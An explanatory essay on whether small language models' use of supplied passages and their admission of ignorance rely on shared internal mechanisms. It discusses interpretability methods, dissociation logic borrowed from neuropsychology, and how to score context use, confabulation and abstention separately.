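# Whether language models' use of supplied context and their admission of ignorance share internal mechanisms

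## Context use, admitted ignorance and how they might be connected

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its trained weights alone, or on supplied context, meaning text in the prompt, such as a passage, that may or may not contain the answer. Context use means giving the answer that the supplied context supports when the model could not have given it unaided. Abstention means saying that it does not know or cannot answer, or rejecting the question's premise, instead of giving a substantive answer. Refusing a harmful request does not count as abstention. A model that should abstain but does not will usually confabulate, giving a specific, confident answer that neither the context nor its own knowledge supports.

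Small language models, those with up to about ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), can use supplied context yet fail to admit ignorance. For example, a model may find a birthplace in a passage about someone it has never encountered, then make one up when the passage is removed. A single mechanism might serve both capacities but work better when the relevant text is supplied. There might instead be two mechanisms, which could be independent or overlap at some stage.

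### One invented person, four prompts

Maren Oskeld, a cartographer, never existed. Suppose someone asks a small model where she was born, in four different ways.

| Prompt | Competent response | What it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | "I don't know of this person" | Abstention for want of knowledge in the weights |
| The question with a passage: Oskeld was born in Lima in 1871 and later mapped the fjords of Greenland | "Lima" | Context use |
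| The question with a passage: Oskeld mapped the fjords of Greenland and published her charts in Copenhagen | "The passage does not give her birthplace" | Abstention for want of information in the passage |
| The question with a passage on how bees cool a hive | "I don't know; the passage is about something else" | Ignoring useless text, then abstaining as if it were absent |

The passage gives Lima rather than a Scandinavian town such as Bergen because a model might guess a Scandinavian town from the name, and a lucky guess would look as if the model had read the passage. The third prompt includes Copenhagen as a tempting wrong answer. Tests with long documents contain similar traps. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 17 of 35 models fabricated answers to more than a quarter of the questions about non-existent entities, even at the shortest document length.

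Success with the Lima passage isn't guaranteed either. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models of up to seven billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85–100% of the time from passages certain to contain it, mostly because they ignored the passage. Adding context also overturned 42–64% of the answers that the models had previously got right, and the presence of text mattered more than its quality. The bee passage is included because a passage can change a reply without providing useful information.

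An invented person such as Oskeld has an advantage over a real one in testing whether a model reads its context, because the model's weights contain no facts about Oskeld. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient, so a right answer about a real person is weak evidence that the model read the context. *PhantomBench* (2026) also offers evidence that behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for behaviour on rare real ones. The proxy is imperfect for the model's internal activity, though. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a measure of how dispersed that activity is to try to tell fabricated names from real names the model did not know. A pure measure of familiarity should have scored about 0.5 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and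 1.0 is perfect separation, but the dispersion measure scored 0.70 to 0.82. The model's internal response to a made-up name may therefore depend partly on how the name looks.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An answer can be missing from the model's weights, as with the question alone, or from the supplied text, as with the Copenhagen passage. For Oskeld, it is missing from both whenever the passage doesn't give it, so the two gaps are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. If someone asks where Marie Curie was born and supplies a passage that mentions only her Nobel Prizes, the passage lacks the answer, but nearly any model has it in its weights. With the Lima passage, the answer is in the text but not in the weights.

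Two internal signals could correspond to these. A familiarity signal is activity inside the model that differs between entities it knows and entities it does not. A sufficiency signal is activity that differs between passages that contain the answer and passages that lack it. Joren and colleagues say a question and its context have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. The answer need not be true, so a passage that wrongly placed Curie's birth in Lima would count as sufficient. In their view, the ideal model combines its own knowledge with the context, answers when together they hold enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. It should say "Warsaw" despite the unhelpful passage about Curie, unless the prompt tells it to use only the passage, an exception that matters for scoring.

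The two kinds of ignorance also produce different errors. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness violations, in which a model misuses the context, from factuality violations, in which the answer reflects errors in the model's internal knowledge. Answering "Copenhagen" to the third prompt is a faithfulness violation, while making up a birthplace in reply to the bare question is a factuality violation.

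*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) divides the cases differently, separating information missing from the question (a sum that omits a quantity), information missing from the passage, and matters that nobody knows, such as whether mathematics was invented or discovered. The paper points out that all three call for abstention but need not share an internal representation. Its tests do not settle whether questions with no known answer have a separate one. These questions cannot stand in for questions about unfamiliar entities, meaning people, places and things about which a model has little or no parametric knowledge, because somebody knows where an obscure real cartographer was born even if the model does not.

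### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a rare surname like Oskeld will probably become two or three fragments. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector at each token position, as it moves through the layers, is called the residual stream, and its values at any point are among the model's activations. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so after the last layer the stream is the sum of the original token vector and every layer's output.

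Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and brings over a mixture of their information. If the prompt contains the Lima passage, a head at the end of the question can attend to "Lima" and carry it forward. Heads that copy relevant tokens from the context into the answer this way are called retrieval heads. The MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. Earlier research links MLP layers to the recall of stored facts.

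Recall without a passage also uses attention. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced it in Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. Early attention heads gather the parts of an entity's name into its last token, and later heads extract attributes, such as a birthplace, and move them to the final position. Reading from a passage and recall therefore both end with heads moving information to the position where the answer begins. This gives some reason to suspect that they share a stage, though they may use different heads.

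At the final position the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use these scores to express the choice between answering and abstaining as a single number:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

Here z(abstain) is the highest score among 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown", and z(answer) is the highest score among all other tokens. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In their ten models the sign of Δ agreed with the full written response 97.6% of the time. Because the residual stream is a sum, Δ is one too:

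Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Each v is the contribution of one attention head or MLP layer, and κ collects the remaining terms. The split is exact only if one holds the model's final rescaling step fixed. A positive v pushes towards an answer and a negative v towards abstention, so researchers can ask which components determine whether the model answers or abstains.

### Tools for looking inside

Some tools read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a passage contains the answer. A direction is a vector in activation space along which such a property varies. The simplest way to get one is to subtract the average activation for one class from the average for the other. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned features, or latents,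 few of which are active at once. Ferrando and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 that respond almost exclusively to known entities and others that respond to unknown ones. One of the latter fires on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about familiarity signals, which might only correlate with abstention. Other tools test for use by intervening in the model's computation. Steering replaces the activations x with x + αd during a run, where d is a direction and α sets the strength, and the experimenter checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution or deletes a direction from the activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, an experimenter can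 insert activations from a prompt about a known entity into a run on a prompt about an unknown one, then measure how much of the first prompt's answer comes back.

### Three accounts

Answering can be divided into four stages: the model detects the entity in question, looks for information about it, judges whether there is enough, and then answers or abstains. Real models may not separate these stages so neatly, but the stages help in comparing accounts of how context use and admitted ignorance are connected, which differ in where they place the connection.

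On the shared account, context use and admitted ignorance depend on the same search and the same judgement of its result. One process looks for Oskeld's birthplace in the passage and in what the weights supply about the name. The model answers "Lima" if the search is judged to have succeeded and "I don't know" if it is judged to have failed. A model that reads well but confabulates without a passage would then have a working search and a judgement that accepts too weak a result when there is no text.

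The separate account holds that context use and abstention run in parallel. For context use, attention heads match the question to the passage and copy the answer, regardless of what the weights store about Oskeld. For abstention, the model detects an unfamiliar name, and that signal raises the score of a reply such as "I don't know". The two processes meet only at the scores for the next token. Brink and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that favours part of this account, since it traced parametric and contextual knowledge through largely distinct attention circuits. However, a model could draw on the two sources of answers through distinct routes and still use a shared route to decide whether to answer.

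On the partly shared account, the searches are separate but their results feed a common stage. That stage is most likely the last step, where a familiarity signal from the name and a sufficiency signal from the passage could both affect a single choice between answering and abstaining. Each signal seems able to affect that choice. Ferrando and colleagues changed abstention by steering with unknown-entity latents, and *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that directions for unanswerable passage questions also influence abstention causally. Nguyen and colleagues identified a possible common stage, a small set of components (a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLP layers) that affects Δ across questions with and without a passage. But they chose their candidates on pooled data, so the set could include components that matter for only one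 kind of question, and their questions without a passage concerned things nobody knows. The overlap could also begin earlier, at the search, if the heads that fetch an entity's attributes also fetch information from passages. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction weakens the attention of these attribute-fetching heads.

Every account has to explain why the model answers when given the Lima passage. Oskeld's name is as unfamiliar with the passage as without it, so if unfamiliarity alone produced abstention, the model would abstain both times. This is hardest to explain for a mechanism that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. A "can't answer" circuit is on by default, and features for known entities inhibit it, so the model answers about Michael Jordan but declines to answer about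 the unknown "Michael Batkin". For such a model to answer from a passage about Batkin, something in the passage has to turn off this circuit in place of familiarity. The accounts disagree on whether it does so through the known-entity features or by another route.

The three accounts make different predictions about one experiment, in which the experimenter ablates the components that let a model take "Lima" from the passage, then asks the model about Oskeld and Marie Curie with no passage. The shared account predicts that the model will become worse at telling them apart, abstaining on Curie or confabulating about Oskeld. A rise in abstention on Oskeld would prove little by itself, since a broken search finds nothing for anyone. The separate account predicts no change. The partly shared account predicts no change if the damage is before the common stage, and impairment of both capacities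 if the damage is to the common stage itself. Impairment of one capacity but not the other, called a dissociation, would count against the shared account, subject to some conditions on how the experimenter did the ablation.

### What depends on the answer

Developers often train small models to answer from passages that a search system retrieves. If the shared account is right, that training could also make a model more likely to admit ignorance when no passage is present. If the separate account is right, the training would not change how often the model confabulates about people like Oskeld, and developers would have to train abstention separately. If the partly shared account is right, the benefit depends on whether training changes the common stage or only the reading that comes before it.

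Training models on supplied passages has not reliably improved their abstention, even when they are tested on questions with passages. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned open models with information about whether the context was sufficient, but hallucination was still hard to reduce. One of the models, Mistral 3, abstained more often after fine-tuning but also gave fewer correct answers.

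## What a dissociation can show about mechanisms

A small model that reads passages well but confabulates without them has one capacity and largely lacks another. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thought and behaviour, have long interpreted patterns like this. The French physician Bouillaud argued in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt either one alone. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber clearly defined this pattern, called a double dissociation, and held that only it could establish that a deficit is specific to one function.

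### Single and double dissociations

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) defines a strong single dissociation as a case in which a patient performs one task very much better than another. If another patient shows the opposite pattern, the two cases form a double dissociation. In a well-known example from reading, patient KT could read all the regular words and made-up words in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones (words like "pint"). Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers concluded that reading has two routes, one that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule. However, the same cases fit two modules in series, so a double dissociation can suggest that two parts exist without showing how they connect.

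A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. If both tasks use the same mechanism, mild damage to it can impair only the harder one. Bullinaria demonstrated this with a small neural network trained on regular items, which followed a consistent pattern, and irregular items, which did not. The network had no separate part for either kind. It learned the regular items first, and they survived longest as he removed connections. But when irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones in training, the irregular items became more robust.

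Likewise, a language model trained far more on copying answers from text than on admitting ignorance could be good at using context and poor at abstaining, even if one mechanism serves both.

### How one system can look like two

A double dissociation can also come from a single resource. Suppose that context use and abstention depend on the same resource, and that as damage reduces it, context use declines in proportion while abstention stays high at first and then collapses. A mildly damaged model might score 70% on context use and 95% on abstention, and a badly damaged one 30% and 10%. The mildly damaged model does better on abstention than on context use, and the badly damaged one does the reverse, but the mildly damaged model outscores the other on both tasks. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It does not explain the scores of the reading patients CAV and PW. CAV read 55% of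 abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%, so each patient outperformed the other on one kind of word.

Even a crossover like that rules out a single process only if more of the process helps both tasks. Willingness to answer fails this condition, since it helps context use and hurts abstention. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process could mimic both single and double dissociations, and they proposed a stricter test called the reversed association. It requires two findings. Scores on the two tasks must rise together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out why a single process p cannot produce this. Write the two scores as

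t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)

and assume that each score either always rises or always falls as p increases. The two scores must then always move together or always move in opposite directions, and a reversed association requires both.

A reversed association does not show that the two processes are independent. In Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, one process fully determines the other (p₂ = −p₁²). If a task's score is p₁ + p₂, it equals p₁ − p₁², which rises as p₁ increases to 0.5 and then falls. The score on another task that depends only on p₂ would fall throughout, so the pair would show a reversed association. According to their analysis, a reversed association can also occur when both tasks use both processes.

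In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed several non-modular systems that could yield double dissociations when damaged, including ones with overlapping processing regions, but he saw no sign that two lesions within a properly distributed network could produce a strong one. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) seemed to provide an example. It examined a network that Plaut and Shallice had trained to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Some connections carried information from the letters towards the units that represented meaning, and others ran between the meaning units and a set of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on an exact meaning. Removing connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

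Abstract and concrete words each used both sets of connections, so neither set was a module for one kind of word. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning and made less use of the clean-up units. Bullinaria accepts the result but points out that the two sets contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, so he thinks the disagreement is over what to call a module. A double dissociation can therefore arise when two tasks depend on the same parts to different degrees, which is closer to the partly shared account than to the separate one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* extends the finding to a network with less scope for specialised parts.

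Chance can also produce double dissociations. Lesions of equal size had different effects on Plaut's network, so he warned against relying on single cases. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), attributed apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve, since a few copies will show each pattern if the network is damaged often enough. Bullinaria found that very small networks are especially prone to this, because losing one unit can change an output drastically. The apparent double dissociations faded as he made the networks larger. Using a large network offers less protection when researchers select lesions by their effects. Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand attention heads, and if researchers ablate them one at a time and report the two with the most opposite effects, they may have found only the tails of the distribution.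 Researchers can guard against this by choosing the heads on one set of questions and testing them on another.

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic lesions to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system will typically not reveal its modules. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is unreliable as an abstract principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits. He notes that a single dissociation can be informative. Phonological dyslexia, WB's condition, is hard for some network models to reproduce, so it is evidence against them even without a patient who shows the opposite pattern.

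### Differences between models

Researchers who study language models may use "dissociation" for a difference between two models, a difference between items within one model, or a selective effect of an intervention. Comparing two models is the closest of these to comparing patients in neuropsychology, but neuropsychologists usually assume that the patients' brains were organised alike before the damage. Two language models may differ in size, training text and later tuning, and may never have had the same organisation. Suppose one model uses supplied context well but confabulates, while another abstains well when it lacks an answer but uses context badly. This would be evidence that training can produce either ability without much of the other, but the mechanisms within each model would remain unknown.

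Models can also behave differently when they carry the same information. Suppose that a model represents an entity's familiarity as one number. For unknown entities, this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and for known entities one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known entity scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one:

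AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores. The signal is nearly perfect, but how often the model abstains depends on the threshold below which it abstains.

| Threshold | Abstains on unknown entities | Abstains on known entities |
|---|---|---|
| −2.05 | 2% | Almost never |
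| 0.5 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

With a threshold of −2.05, the model would answer questions about 98% of the entities it does not know, even though the signal separates them almost completely from the ones it does. Confabulation is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot detect its own ignorance. If known entities averaged only 1 on the signal, the AUROC would fall to 0.76, but a threshold of 1.5 would still make the model abstain on 93% of unknown entities, along with 69% of known ones. Frequent abstention is thus equally poor evidence that a model can detect its ignorance, and a fair test has to include both known and unknown entities.

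To extend the example to passages, suppose that a passage containing the answer raises an unknown entity's score by 3, and that the model copies the answer correctly whenever it decides to answer. With the threshold at −2.05, it would answer nearly every question that came with a passage and abstain on only 2% of those that did not. Small models that read but confabulate behave this way, and here one score and one threshold produce both behaviours. With the threshold at 1.5, the model would get 93% right with a passage and abstain on 93% without one. Raising the threshold increases abstention and reduces correct answers. Mistral 3 changed in the same way when Joren and colleagues fine-tuned it, though their result does not show that a threshold was responsible.

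Even a reversed association would not rule out this shared mechanism. With the threshold at 1.5, halving the spread of the scores would raise both context use and abstention from 93% to 99.9%. Moving the threshold would improve one and worsen the other. Together these changes would produce a reversed association, although both capacities depend on the same signal and the same threshold.

Real familiarity signals may not be normally distributed or have equal spread. The example shows only that behaviour can vary widely while the signal stays the same.

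### Differences between items

Comparing items within one model removes differences in training and size. A model might use a supplied passage about one obscure cartographer but make up facts about her without it. For another cartographer, it might ignore the passage but admit ignorance when the passage is missing. If this happened reliably, the two capacities would have to depend on different properties of the questions. They could still share components, because a single mechanism can respond to several properties. Failures of both capacities on the same names would also be ambiguous, because a name that splits into unusual tokens, for instance, could disrupt two separate mechanisms.

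Average scores don't show whether a model and a patient fail on the same items. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can match a patient's proportions of errors exactly while failing on unrelated items. They compared 88 people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, with a 13-billion-parameter model that names pictures. They disturbed the model's weights with random noise and measured whether the same pictures were difficult for the model and the patients.

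The model has no stage that assembles speech sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that it would agree with patients on errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not on two sound-related categories, one of which includes errors like "mat" for "cat". Across 175 pictures, model and patients showed no significant correlation in the two sound-related categories (0.11 and 0.08), while correlations in the other six ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues also specified results that would have refuted their explanation, such as a split between common and rare errors. However, the prediction wasn't entirely blind, because their earlier work had found that the model did not make "mat" errors at the rates seen in patients.

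To run a similar test for context use and abstention, researchers would first specify the entities on which each account predicts both will fail, then score the model on both behaviors for each entity.

### Lesions within one model

An intervention gives stronger evidence about mechanisms because the experimenter can compare the same model on the same questions before and after. If ablating certain heads impairs context use but leaves abstention intact, the model depends on those heads more for context use than for abstention. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used interventions to study a similarly structured question in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* In people, largely separate brain regions appear to support formal competence, such as grammar, and functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. The paper tests whether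 the mechanisms for these are similarly separate in five language models with two to eight billion parameters.

They looked for a circuit for each of ten tasks. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can perform a task while the experimenter corrupts everything else. For "The keys on the cabinet", the model should continue with "are". The researchers ran it on this prompt but replaced the activity outside the candidate circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They measured how much of the original behaviour survived:

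F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's score, m_C is its score with only the circuit intact, and m₀ is its score on the corrupted prompt. They kept the smallest circuit they found with F of at least 0.85, then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs the other task.

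| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Hanna and colleagues' circuits for formal tasks overlap with each other hardly more than with circuits for functional tasks, so overlap gives little sign of a unified system for formal tasks. Cross-task faithfulness supports a division between formal and functional tasks, more clearly when the circuits were built from whole components or individual neurons. They argue that this measure gives more weight to the components that matter most. Because the two measures disagree, low overlap between a context-use circuit and an abstention circuit would be little evidence by itself that the mechanisms are separate. It would need to be compared with the overlap between two context-use circuits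 and between two abstention circuits.

High overlap also needs careful interpretation, since two tasks can share components just because nearly everything the model does requires them. For example, every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLP layers, which they call an MLP backbone.

Among the functional tasks, naming a country's capital draws on parametric knowledge, while reporting which object the prompt placed in Box F draws on supplied context. The circuits for naming a capital from its country and a country from its capital overlapped by 0.43, and those for three tasks that require tracking things in the prompt overlapped by 0.27 on average. Both figures are well above the median for all pairs, which fits partly distinct routes for recall and reading. However, no task involved abstention and the models had no instruction tuning, so the results do not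 bear on what determines whether a model answers or abstains.

### Controls for general damage

Hanna and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a similar prompt because the more common method, setting them to zero, can mislead. Activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so zeroing them can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Performance may then drop because of the abnormal state rather than the loss of the component's contribution. They add that showing that a component is necessary does not establish that it is sufficient, or that the experimenter has found everything relevant.

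Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of weights they identified as most important across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary. A model this damaged would fail tests of both context use and abstention, so its failures would not show whether the two share a mechanism. Cui and colleagues included models with random lesions for comparison. They also made lesions specific to one language, which had more selective effects and preserved the model's overall function.

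A random lesion of the same size is a useful control, but it may do far less general damage than the targeted one. It is therefore better to also compare lesions that impair an unrelated ability, such as grammar, by the same amount. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models of about one billion parameters, and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia. Lesions to attention layers produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses and lesions to MLP layers did so in 59.4%, but the mix of symptoms differed. It still differed when they compared lesions that had caused a similar number of symptoms overall, so general damage alone could not account for the difference.

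Roll and colleagues treat their lesions as a controlled stress test, not as a demonstration of what a component normally does. They also found that larger models need heavier lesions. In a seven-billion-parameter model, ablating one layer's component produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and MLP lesions returned only when they ablated several layers at once. This makes the separate account harder to test, because it predicts that damage to context use will leave abstention unchanged, and an unchanged score may also mean that the lesion was too weak. An unchanged abstention score is informative only if the same lesion clearly impairs context use.

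### What each account still needs

A model that reads passages well but confabulates when it doesn't know the answer shows a single dissociation. A model with one shared mechanism could behave this way if the two tasks differed in difficulty or in how much it had practiced them, or if its threshold for answering were low. A model with separate mechanisms could too, if its mechanism for reading were good and its mechanism for abstention poor. A second model that abstained well but couldn't read passages would complete a double dissociation, but comparisons between models with different training are uncertain. Deciding whether the mechanism is shared requires interventions on a single model. These experiments should test how well the model distinguishes known from unknown entities, since a change in threshold alone could alter how often it abstains.

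If context use and admission of ignorance share mechanisms, lesions chosen for their effect on either one should also impair the other. The two impairments should grow together as the lesions become more severe, and should be larger than those from random lesions that do the same general damage.

To support the claim that the two capacities use separate mechanisms, researchers would need to find a double dissociation within one model. One lesion would have to impair the model's use of context while leaving intact its ability to tell known entities from unknown ones, and a different lesion would have to do the opposite. Both results would have to hold on questions that weren't used to choose the lesions. Because Plaut's network produced a double dissociation without separate modules, researchers would also need to search thoroughly for a component on which both capacities specifically depend,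 and find none.

The partly shared account requires evidence of the same crossover, plus a lesion elsewhere that impairs both capacities but leaves grammar and general text prediction intact. If the lesion could impair those too, the MLP backbone would count as a common stage for almost any two tasks.

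## How the two capacities are measured separately

A lesion experiment needs separate scores for context use and abstention, and the experimenter has to know which answers the model could have given from memory. Researchers can get all of this by sorting questions by whether the model answers them without a passage, then asking each question again with different passages.

### Crossing knowledge with context

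Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, sampled ten answers to each question with no passage in the prompt. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers matched the reference exactly and as unknown if none did, and they discarded the rest. They sorted the questions separately for each model because models differ in which questions they can answer.

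A model that gets a question wrong in all ten attempts may still know the answer. If it gets the question right one time in ten on average, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing it all ten times. Sorting questions into known and unknown also works only if the prompt pushes the model to answer, because a cautious model might decline questions it could have got right. If an experiment alters the model, the questions should be sorted by the unaltered version's answers. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), a paper on training models to abstain, sorts its test questions by the untuned model's answers.

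Combining the two groups from this sort with four kinds of prompt gives eight conditions, each with its own correct response. The misleading passage here gives the birthplace of a colleague of the person in question.

| Question | No passage | Passage with the answer | Insufficient passage | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: where was Marie Curie born? | "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" |
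| Unfamiliar: where was Maren Oskeld born? | Abstain | "Lima" | Abstain | Abstain |

The table applies to prompts that let the model use its own knowledge. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) uses the same rule, under which the model should abstain only when neither its weights nor the passage contains the answer.

Only the "Lima" cell measures context use cleanly, because the model would answer "Warsaw" even without the passage. Kim and colleagues therefore left out known questions whose passages agreed with the model's own answer. They replaced the answer in the passage with a false one and expected the model to follow the passage. A model that keeps its original answer may have processed the passage correctly but given more weight to its memory, so this version tests both whether the model can use the passage and whether it favors the passage over its memory.

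Oskeld's empty-prompt and insufficient-passage cells both call for abstention, but a model's score in one can't replace its score in the other. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features added to *Minecraft* after a cut-off date and retrieved passages only from earlier documentation. Adding these passages, which lacked the answer, significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with its reasoning mode on or off). *DisentQA* (2022), an early attempt to score the capacities separately, combined random and empty contexts in a single abstention measure, which could hide such a difference.

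Some studies compare the two kinds of ignorance using different datasets for each. Nguyen and colleagues took questions without passages from collections of unsolved or unanswerable questions, and questions with passages from reading-comprehension sets, some of which require combining several documents. The two groups of questions therefore differed in topic, wording and number of reasoning steps, as well as in whether they had a passage. Asking the same question about the same entity in every condition avoids these extra differences.

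### Four rates

Let U be the set of questions about unfamiliar entities and K the set of known questions. Four rates describe most of what matters:

Context-use accuracy = correct answers on U with the answering passage / size of U

Confabulation rate = specific, unsupported answers on U with no passage / size of U

Abstention rate on unknown items = abstentions on U with no passage / size of U

False abstention rate = abstentions on K with no passage / size of K

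The last three also apply to insufficient and misleading passages, and each passage type needs its own figures. The confabulation and abstention rates may total less than 100%, because a model can also ramble, return nothing or guess correctly.

An abstention rate means little without the false abstention rate. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and passages so that some no longer had a supported answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of those it should have answered. The two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 on one of their benchmarks, roughly as expected if models differed mainly in the threshold described earlier.

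*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, so it matches the abstention rate above. Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unknown questions and 20% of known ones. With 100 of each, 60 of its 80 abstentions are appropriate, so precision is 75%. With 100 unknown and 400 known questions, the same model's precision is 43%.

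Composite scores make the two capacities harder to separate. Kim and colleagues report a measure called reliability:

Rely = Ans × Truth + (1 − Ans) × Acc

Ans is the share of questions the model answers, Truth is the share it either answers correctly or declines, and Acc is the share it answers correctly. If a is Acc and b is the share declined, the formula simplifies to a + b(1 − b). A model that answers 60 questions correctly and 40 wrongly scores 0.60, as does a model that answers 35 correctly and 15 wrongly and declines the other 50. Scoring these models equally may be acceptable for choosing a product, but it would hide an intervention that improved one capacity and worsened the other.

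### Invented, obscure and new entities

Testing abstention with invented names may make it look easier than it is. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with questions about artworks and research papers. Half the questions were about fabricated items and half were about niche ones (works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations). Both halves used the same question templates, with 50 questions in each category. Models abstained more on the fabricated items and struggled more with the niche ones.

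Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated item has no consistent traces in the training data, while a niche one has traces that encourage a guess. They tested large models, and a small model might have retained no traces of either. A low citation count also doesn't prove that a particular model lacks the answer, so some niche questions may have belonged in the known set. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about *PhantomBench*'s evidence that non-existent concepts are a good proxy for rare real ones. Both findings could be right if models confabulate at different rates about the two kinds of item, but those that confabulate most about one also confabulate most about the other.

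A third option is to ask about new entities. Copper horse armor is a real *Minecraft* item, but its documentation appeared only in July 2025, after the cut-off that Thakur and colleagues chose. They checked whether it and similar items had leaked into training data by asking the models the questions without any passage and looking for correct answers.

The kind of entity also affects what counts as abstention. When asked about the new armor, Qwen3 32B falsely replied that no such item existed. The same reply about Maren Oskeld would be correct, though the model may have no better grounds for it. The definition used here counts rejecting a premise as abstention, whereas Thakur and colleagues count a denial as an error because the model cannot verify it. Without passages, they found that turning on the reasoning mode significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because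 the models began to deny premises instead. That finding changes if denials count as abstentions, but the effect of adding passages remains. Recording denials separately lets readers apply either rule.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues ran every question with two prompts. The first asked for an answer, and models nearly always gave one. The second told the model that it could reply "unanswerable" if the context was unhelpful and it lacked the knowledge, and included an example of such a reply. The second prompt lowered accuracy in every model. With that prompt and a passage that didn't contain the answer, Llama 3 70B abstained on 43.3% of the questions it could answer unaided.

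The wording of the permission matters too. Muhamed and colleagues' prompt restricts the model to the supplied context. When Thakur and colleagues tried it on their own questions, models declined many they should have answered. A fair comparison uses the same instructions in all eight cells. Otherwise the experimenter may mistake the effect of a changed prompt for an effect of the passage.

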